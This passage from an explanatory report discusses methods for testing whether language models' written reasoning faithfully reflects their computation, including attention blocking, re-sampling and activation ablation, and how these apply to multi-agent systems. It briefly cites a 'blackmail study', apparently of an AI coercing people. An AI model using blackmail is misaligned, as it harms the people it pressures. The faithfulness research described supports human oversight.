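The second method agreed with re-sampling in direction for 19 of 20 chains, but the average correlation was only 0.20. Part of the gap is expected, because blocking attention aims to capture a sentence's direct effect on a later one, while re-sampling also includes indirect effects through what comes between them. Random variation in the re-sampled runs lowers the correlation further. The agreement is too weak for either method to replace the other.

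Other researchers alter the activations themselves. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for internal concepts that a model uses both when it reasons in writing and when it answers directly. They removed these shared concepts and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. The effect was largest in the middle to late layers. Similarity between the text and the internal concepts didn't reliably predict whether those concepts affected the answer, so they argue that establishing faithfulness requires a causal test.

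*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a related experiment on arithmetic, which found that the written steps causally affected the answer in larger models but found no such effect in smaller ones. This is encouraging for current models, which are larger still, though written steps are especially likely to matter in arithmetic.

The experiments on maths and arithmetic involved one model working on one problem. A team of agents is harder to study because its contexts are long, its tools return unpredictable text, and the cause of one agent's action may be in another agent's message. The blackmail study is closer to an agent's work, but it re-sampled text and didn't examine activations. Methods that examine activations also require access to the model's weights. If the shop ran Records on an open-weight model and the other two agents on commercial ones, its developer could use these methods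 only on Records.
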